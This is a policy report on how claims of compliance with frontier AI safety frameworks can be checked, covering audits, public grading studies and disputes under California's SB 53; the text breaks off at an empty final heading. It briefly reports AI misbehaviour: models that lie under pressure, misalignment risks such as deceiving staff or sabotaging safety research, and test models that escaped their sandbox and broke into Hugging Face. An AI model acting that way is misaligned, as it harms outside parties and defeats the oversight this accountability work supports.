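# Claims of compliance with AI safety frameworks: certification, attestation and third-party audit

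## What it takes to check a claim of compliance

A claim of compliance is a statement by an organisation that it meets a named standard, law, pledge or policy. Companies that build the most capable AI models make many such claims, often about their own safety frameworks. A safety framework describes how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Some laws call it a frontier AI framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had a published framework in May 2025.

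Outsiders rarely see enough to know whether a company follows its framework, and the same can be true of its own board and of staff on other projects. An independent body could check on their behalf. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework is good enough to contain the risks. A company can keep every promise in a weak framework, so a clean compliance review does not prove that the company is operating safely.

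### The parts of a checkable claim

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out what accountants need in order to check a statement about something other than past financial results. Every such job needs three separate parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, enough evidence and a written report.

For an AI developer, the parties are the company that makes the claim, the checker, and the readers who will rely on the result, say customers or a regulator. The company may read the report too, but it cannot be the only reader. The subject matter has to be something that a checker can identify and measure, such as who had access to a model's weights between January and June. (The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals them can run it.)

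Criteria are the written requirements against which the checker measures the claim. The IAASB accepts laws, published standards and even a company's own code of conduct, provided the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different checkers would reach reasonably consistent results with them in similar circumstances. Readers must also have access to the criteria. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, even for a less thorough check that promises less confidence.

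Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, and when it was recorded at the time rather than recalled later. Direct observation also counts for more than inquiry. For example, an auditor learns more by watching the access system reject an unauthorised login than by asking the security team whether it would. However, the IAASB lets an auditor accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to think otherwise, so an ordinary audit is poorly suited to detecting deliberate deception by a company.

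### Who vouches for whom

The terms used here come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard of two international standards bodies. A self-declaration is a company's own statement that it complies. An audit is a systematic, documented check of evidence against criteria that the auditor must know before starting. A third party is independent both of the organisation being assessed and of those who rely on the result, so a consultant who runs an internal audit under the company's control is not a third party. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or management system meets a standard. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial, and it does not establish that any particular company complies.

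An attestation report is an accountant's signed opinion on a company's statement about its controls, which are the rules and mechanisms the company uses to keep a risk down. One example is the SOC 2 report, which is common in the technology industry. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains management's assertion about the controls and the accountant's opinion on them. Remote attestation is an unrelated technique in which a chip sends a signed message showing which program it is running.

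Two favourable reports can support very different degrees of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the checker reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the checker does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. Limited assurance covers a wide range, so readers can learn little from the label alone. At the low end, it must raise their confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential, and at the high end it falls just short of reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance leaves some uncertainty, because auditors test samples and use judgement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose their own graded scale for AI developers.

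It also matters whether the checker examined a control's design or its operation. Suppose a company requires two people to approve any copying of model weights. Checking the design means working out whether this rule would stop a lone thief if people followed it, and checking the operation means finding out whether they did follow it, week after week. Under the IAASB's rules for reports on service providers' controls, a type 1 report covers only design and gives no assurance that the control achieved its aim. A type 2 report also covers operation, but only for a stated period.

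The certificate most people encounter is for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs an activity. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a former international forum of accreditation bodies, gives quality and environmental management as the most familiar cases. A developer with a certified AI management system, the subject of the standard ISO/IEC 42001, can still release a dangerous model, just as a bakery with a certified food-safety system can still sell a bad loaf. The certificate is evidence that the company has an orderly way of dealing with such problems, but it is not a test result for any model.

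### One sentence, five claims

The statement "We comply with our safety framework" contains at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence. Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of the material a reviewer might use, from public to high. By those ratings, outsiders can't get most of the evidence that would settle the five claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence that would help settle it, with its confidentiality | What public documents allow |
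|---|---|---|
| The company ran the tests | Evaluation results (high), internal reports on experiments (low) | A partial check, where the company publishes results or names outside testers |
| It applied the thresholds as written | Evaluation results (high), process documents (low) | A partial check, where the framework and the published results are both specific |
| The safeguards work | Monitoring systems, system logs, the reviewer's own tests (high) | Almost none, though outsiders can probe the public product |
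| The model weights are secure | Walkthroughs, system logs, tests of live infrastructure (high) | Almost none |
| The right people approved release | Approval emails, board minutes, interviews (medium) | The name of the decision-maker at most, without the record of the decision |

Even "low" in this scheme means an internal document. The partial checks also depend on the company's honesty, because the main public source is the system card, a report that the developer publishes about its own model. Public documents are therefore more useful for exposing non-compliance than for establishing compliance. A reader who finds a test result above a stated threshold, and no sign of the safeguard that the framework requires at that level, has good grounds to suspect a breach, but finding no mismatch shows only that two of the company's documents agree.

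Safeguards are unusual because outsiders can test them without any documents, by attacking the released product. These attacks can reveal weaknesses, but when they fail, the reason may only be the attacker's limits. The public product also may not be the riskiest one. Brundage and colleagues note that developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails.

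Another reason to keep the five claims apart is that an auditor can be right about the part examined while readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error. One of their examples is a company that defends its public interface well but guards its stored model weights poorly. An audit of the interface could be accurate, yet a thief who took the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

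### Criteria that companies write for themselves

A company that writes its own criteria can set them low, or word them so loosely that almost any conduct complies. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which described its risk thresholds as "speculative" and subject to refinement. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 framework, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Because "may" leaves the company free to seek that input or not, an auditor could not find a breach either way.

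The accountants' rules do not disqualify such criteria solely because of who wrote them. As a remedy, Homewood and colleagues discuss translating each commitment into an objective, and each objective into controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". In their mock example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after release. The controls include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of the threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer could test a random selection of controls like these.

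This makes the check much firmer, but the company or a firm it hires will usually choose the controls. The two monitors might be in place and the quarterly reviews scheduled while the safety case is out of date. The more a reviewer relies on items that are easy to mark, the greater the risk that a company completes the checklist without meeting its original commitment. Companies could also fix part of the problem in the commitment's wording by replacing "may" with a stated condition, such as "if a model reaches this result, then we will consult outside experts."

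### Evidence that stays inside

AI developers have good reasons for much of their secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and a full account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Developers also already withhold details of how a model might contribute to chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them could spread dangerous knowledge. Sharing such information with even one trusted reviewer adds some risk. Homewood and colleagues describe how an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a cloud security review and later used it to reach banking data at Capital One. They also cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

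But the same secrecy can also hide information that is merely embarrassing. According to Brundage and colleagues, public reports rarely give the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When information is redacted, meaning removed from a document before others see it, readers cannot tell whether it was a detail about weapons or an embarrassing admission.

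The case for secrecy is stronger for some of the five claims than for others. It is very strong for the defences around model weights but much weaker for approval of a release, because a company could publish who made the decision and when without helping anyone steal the model or build a weapon.

Companies can keep evidence from the public and still show it to a reviewer. They already show sensitive material to financial auditors and to penetration testers, whom they hire to break into their systems. A reviewer can work in a secure reading room, with a log of every file opened, and publish only a summary. But employees may withhold information from a reviewer because they fear retaliation, or because a written record that the company knew of a harm could later support a negligence claim. Readers still cannot see the evidence themselves, so they must trust the reviewer instead of the company.

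### Who pays the checker

ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An independent auditor can still lose impartiality when the audited company chooses and pays it. A harsh report may lose the auditor next year's contract, and the incentive to be lenient is stronger if the auditor also sells the company consulting. Concern for reputation counters that incentive, since a pass is worth less from an auditor known for giving them easily. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access. As Brundage and colleagues point out, even an evaluator who takes no fee needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model.

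The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years running, and risked losing their licence for inaccurate reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent teams to repeat the measurements and found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particulates, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

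The researchers then changed the incentives for about half of the 473 plants in a randomised experiment. The scheme assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, rechecked a sample of their readings and, in the second year, tied their pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors across both groups of plants, so it did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The 80% figure probably does not carry over to AI, but the experiment shows that auditors with formal qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules can still produce worthless reports if the client pays them.

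Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay for AI audits, including payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator and an industry levy, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence on how they perform. A badly designed audit system could leave the public worse off than having no audits. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warn that such a system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

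### What a pass is worth

A passed audit should raise a reader's confidence only so far as a non-compliant company would have failed it. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident that a firm complies, and that compliant firms pass the audit 95% of the time. Out of 100 such firms, 80 comply and 76 of those pass. If the 20 non-compliant firms pass half the time, they add another 10 passes. The reader's confidence after a pass is then

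0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.76 / 0.86 ≈ 88%.

If a stricter auditor passes only 10% of non-compliant firms, the calculation becomes 0.76 / 0.78, or about 97%. If every firm passes, confidence stays at 80%, the same as before the audit. Passing more of the compliant firms makes little difference. If all of them passed in the first case, confidence would rise only from 88% to 89%.

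The particulate readings from Gujarat allow a rough version of the same sum with real data. On the rechecks, 41% of plants were within the limit. Auditors passed 93%. Even if every plant that they failed was truly over the limit, only 41 of every 93 passes were deserved, so a pass raised the chance that a plant complied from 41% to 44% at best. (Emissions vary from week to week, so some of the disagreement may be innocent.)

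How far a claim of compliance can be trusted depends on how often non-compliant firms pass, and an audit report does not contain that number. Finding it requires someone to check the auditors' work. In Gujarat, researchers did this by paying a second team to sample the same chimneys again. Smoke is easier to recheck than some of the claims in a safety framework, since nobody can go back and measure whether the right people approved a release.

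## Grading companies' pledges and frameworks from public documents

The easiest way to check a claim of compliance is to compare what a company promised with what it has published. A grader doesn't need the company's permission and can apply the same questions to every company. But most promises about AI safety concern things that happen inside the company, so they are hard to check this way.

### The 2023 White House commitments

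In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised that they and outside experts would red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining commitments were to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

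The three-page text carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company whose models trailed the best could have complied without doing anything. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

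Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the commitments into 30 short passages and turned each into a yes-or-no question. A company earned the point if the researchers found enough evidence in its own documents, as of the end of 2024, that it had done what the passage required. They did not count leaks or press reports, so each company largely controlled its own score.

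Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is not high. Vague promises such as "protecting children" make agreement hard. Meta earned the point for this promise by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct worked against the promise.

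The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights (23% on average), rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and red-teaming (35%). The paper's abstract gives the average for weight security as 17%. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which is listed in the text among the companies with no points for weight security but has all three points in the tables. The overall average of 53% includes those three points.

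The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but the researchers gave full marks to companies whose models generate neither. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way.

Several signatories had already published accounts of how they were keeping the commitments, but the researchers rejected parts of these accounts. Meta, for example, counted its public releases as information sharing, but the researchers read that pledge as requiring more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

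### One point for insider threats

The commitment on model weights included "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak the weights. Adobe scored 0, with the explanation "No relevant evidence found." Anthropic scored 1 because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, indicates that the company has an insider risk programme. Amazon scored 0 because the researchers found nothing specific to its AI model, Nova, though a company-wide programme might well cover it.

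Adobe may have no programme, or it may have an excellent one that it keeps private for security reasons. Anthropic received its point because its own policy mentions a programme. The researchers did not see who runs that programme, what it monitors or whether it has ever raised an alarm. The pledge also asked for protection equal to that of the company's most valuable trade secrets, which a mention in a policy cannot establish.

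A zero is stronger evidence that a company isn't doing the work when companies that do it usually publish it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies run an insider programme, that one in five of those mentions it in public, and that no company claims a programme it doesn't have. Out of 100 companies, 10 would score 1 and 90 would score 0, and 40 of the 90 would have a programme. A zero would then lower the chance that a company has a programme from 50% to only 44%. If four in five mentioned it, a zero would lower the chance to 17%.

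When a company has promised to report something publicly, a zero is good evidence that it broke the promise, unless the researchers missed a document. Amazon, for example, said it had red-teamed its models but did not give the results, so it lost the point for reporting on adversarial tests. Seven of the 30 questions are about public reporting. For most of the others, the score measures disclosure, and the company's actual performance may be better or worse.

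Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing any evidence. They defend the method by noting that the companies made the commitments in public and say they favour transparency. They also recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment and require a progress report, for example after six months.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

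Safety frameworks are longer and more specific than the White House text. Twelve companies that had promised to publish one did so after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Six other companies, including Mistral and Inflection, had not kept the same promise at that time, a breach that anyone outside the companies can confirm.

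The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, marked each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may". They graded only the frameworks, leaving out model reports, research papers and anything else the company had published. The scores therefore measure what a company promised, not whether it kept its promises.

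Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it combined any company's best provision on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 |
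| Identification: finding and describing risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis: setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

These figures come from the results section of the paper's fifth and latest version. Its summary gives a ceiling of 28% for analysis and 51% overall. The four parts count equally, so the 28% figure accounts for the 51% figure.

The wide gap on governance suggests that many companies could improve by copying existing practices. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, and some AI companies have promised similar arrangements. On risk analysis, even a framework combining the companies' best provisions would score only 39%. No company states, for instance, what probability of disaster it would accept. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for doing risk analysis well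 may not exist yet. They deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that its framework does a third of what is feasible today.

### Promises of an audit

Two of the 65 criteria concern audits, one by outsiders and one by the company's own internal auditors.

| Company | Outside audit | Internal audit | What the framework says about outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
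| G42 | 90% | 25% | Annual external audits of compliance with the framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | Roughly annual third-party reviews, of procedure only |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | Outside checks of security and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of adherence to the framework |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | Penetration tests and red-teaming with outsiders |
| Microsoft | 10% | 50% | A remark on the value of external review |
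| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise, with stated levels of access |

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, received its 90% for promising audits, and the score did not depend on whether any took place. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses. That doesn't make the score wrong, because anyone can read the promise, but a grader with no ties to G42 would have been better placed to award it.

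G42 is part of a wider pattern. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations, and the documents don't show which is right. The leaders may have something to learn from the others, or companies with weaker models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

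The reviews Anthropic promises cover only procedure, so Homewood and colleagues would class them as compliance reviews, not adequacy reviews. None of the twelve frameworks promises that outside evaluators can report their findings without interference, and all twelve scored 0% on that criterion. Even a company that does well on outside audits has therefore kept the freedom to edit what evaluators report.

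### Frameworks that changed

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks in 2025, while the study was under way. In February, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement of an imminent threat. By August, it had dropped the first promise and changed the second to "we may notify". Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes.

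Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, with a long public explanation, and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's scores above are for version 2.2, from May 2025, and do not apply to the current text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to 3 June, reports that all five leading companies have published or updated fuller frameworks. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger points.

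Comparing two versions of a document is one of the most reliable checks outsiders can make, because both texts are public and a company can hardly dispute that "will" has become "may". But a company might weaken its wording while its practice stays the same or even improves. The comparison also doesn't show whether companies have broken the promises that remain in force. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model report that its framework had led readers to expect.

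### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition of its index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and gave it a letter grade in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades.

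The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic got a B- in the safety frameworks area, which looks far more generous than 34%, although the experts used a different standard and had later evidence. Companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI, and none scored above D+.

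The experts used public material and a voluntary survey of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies answered the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Those four also ranked lowest. Companies with little to show may have seen no reason to reply, or the experts may have marked them down for lack of information. Readers cannot tell which from the grades. The survey adds detail that outsiders could not otherwise get about the companies that replied, but it is still each company's own account.

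The index is also harder to check than the studies by Wang and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues, which give a reason for every score. Anyone who disagrees with a score for Adobe or G42 can see exactly which reasoning they dispute. The institute publishes the evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential. But its experts can weigh things that a narrow rubric would miss, such as a company lobbying against rules that its leaders say they want.

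The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit about how disasters might unfold and how it will monitor released models. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the index, which also counts testing, research and general transparency. All three exercises put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, so that result is better supported than any single grade, though it may partly reflect how much those two companies publish.

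### Whether grading works

Grading can be useful even when outsiders can't see everything, because a common set of questions lets customers, investors and regulators compare companies that describe themselves in very different terms. Repeated grading also makes it easier to notice when a company drops a promise. When one company publishes a firm commitment, its rivals find it harder to argue that such a commitment is impractical. For each of the three White House questions on weight security, for example, at least one company earned the point, and Wang and colleagues infer that others could disclose more without helping thieves.

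Publicity may also push companies to do better. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The recent record is mixed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index after publishing a more detailed framework, but new laws in California and the European Union were pushing companies in the same direction. Over the same period, with the index already in its second year, bad grades evidently did not stop four of the leading companies from backing away from commitments to pause.

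Grading also mainly puts pressure on what companies write. A company can raise its score by doing more or by describing more of what it already does, which is usually easier. It can also make strong promises to improve its reputation and then fail to keep them, a risk that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. California's law discourages strong promises, since it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Writing "may" instead of "will" therefore reduces a company's legal exposure but also lowers its grade.

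## Alleged and admitted departures from companies' own frameworks under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and legally requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Before then, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than bad publicity. Now a departure can be unlawful even if nobody is harmed, so outsiders have more reason to check each new model against its developer's framework.

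### What SB 53 requires

The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for California legislators. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework under the statute's central provision (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of third parties to assess risks, but the law specifies little about how strict any of this must be.

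A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so for up to a month an outsider could be checking a release against rules that no longer apply. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

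SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its framework, or about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The rule exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption applies only to statements, so a company that sincerely but wrongly believes it is complying may escape a penalty for saying so and still have broken its duty to comply.

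The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The law does not require an audit, although California has twice come close to requiring one. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). A July 2025 draft of SB 53 included annual audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. These would have started only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators then dropped the audit requirement. They also added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million,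 according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain the thinking behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get the power to verify what companies claim. The authors expect the evidence to inform later laws, since legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave the public exposed. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at the state office that receives companies' reports.)

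So far the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services their own summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report certain serious incidents. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Employees can report violations to the Attorney General, which may be the state's best chance of learning something a company would rather not disclose. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Illinois has gone further, with a law requiring annual audits.

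### xAI's limit on lying

The best-known accusations against xAI, Google and OpenAI come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's side of all three disputes and summarises the companies' replies.

In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit. According to Gallagher, the company could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when a prompt pressures it. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models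 do, than in one that only chats.

Neither side disputes the limit or the score, so whether xAI broke its rule depends on which models the framework covered. If the August text applied to every model, xAI broke the rule, even if an exception for coding would have been sensible. A pre-release record showing that staff had considered the limit and judged it irrelevant would be evidence of good faith, but it would not change the text. Either way, the release came about four months before SB 53 took effect.

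xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but since it falls just below the limit on lying, it is presumably the rate of dishonesty.) A margin of one point is too small to mean much. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, the standard error of a 49% score is about 1.6 percentage points, so the same model could easily fail on a second run. A company that runs its own test could also repeat it, or adjust the model's instructions, until the score fell below the limit. There is no public evidence that xAI did this, but it would take a log of every run to rule it out.

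### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

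A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. The following week, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, a public report similar to a system card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that people used it for seven days before its safety report was public.

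The inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The jump in the score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mode that spends longer on each problem can score higher with the same underlying model. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. But the framework's commitment depends on performance, so if the update made Deep Think materially better, Google owed a new evaluation even if the underlying model was unchanged.

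The Google promise that Gallagher quotes was to run evaluations, and the company says it did. The duty to publish a summary comes from SB 53, which applies if the model was new or "substantially modified". Under the law, each company describes in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report, so Google has a large say in whether its update counted.

Two internal records would settle most of the dispute. One is the deployment log for 12 February, which would show which model was answering Deep Think requests. The other is the dated results of the extra evaluations. If the log shows a newer model, the spokesperson's first answer was wrong, and the Attorney General could ask whether the mistake was reasonable.

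### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. At the High level in cybersecurity, a model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws. A table in the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale inside the company. These safeguards are meant to contain a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research.

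On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had set out its defence in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It calls its framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it meant to require the safeguards only when strong hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy.

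The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column of the framework's table that describes the risk. The next column, which lists the safeguards, has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher cites two other commentators who agree. But the only reason for misalignment safeguards given in the risk column is the danger from an autonomous model, which fits OpenAI's reading. So does a second table, which lists a report on misalignment safeguards as the response to long-range autonomy.

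*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, was published in April 2025, ten months before anyone had a stake in how the table was interpreted. It gives the same interpretation as the Midas Project, but qualifies it with "probably". The critics' interpretation is more natural, though OpenAI did not invent the uncertainty after the fact.

If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI's own account is strong evidence of a breach. The company had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledges in the system card that such monitoring does not prevent harm in a way adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

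Even on OpenAI's reading, the release depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no robust tests for. It relied instead on substitutes such as a benchmark of computer terminal tasks, and on the opinion of its internal Safety Advisory Group. It also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities, treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it.

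The system card includes evidence on both sides. The model passed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and the company said its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular.

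Drafts and emails from early 2025 would show what the framework's drafters meant, and the Safety Advisory Group's minutes would show whether it considered the condition about autonomy before approving the release. Anyone checking compliance would also need to know how widely staff were using the model, since the rule covers only large-scale use. But the drafters' intentions might not determine whether OpenAI complied, because the public and the Attorney General have only the published text. OpenAI's openness about the ambiguity may help it under the good-faith exemption, but that exemption does not cover the duty to comply.

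A second accusation followed in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that models being tested on their hacking skills had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of them seemed to have met the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach the threshold is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The models had found a previously unknown flaw and worked for days without direction, which supports Calvin's view, and Hugging Face wrote that they found weaknesses in its defences far faster than a person could. However, a Politico article quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes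 the techniques as within the reach of most skilled hackers. OpenAI's internal assessment of the model would show whether the company considered the threshold.

### What California has done

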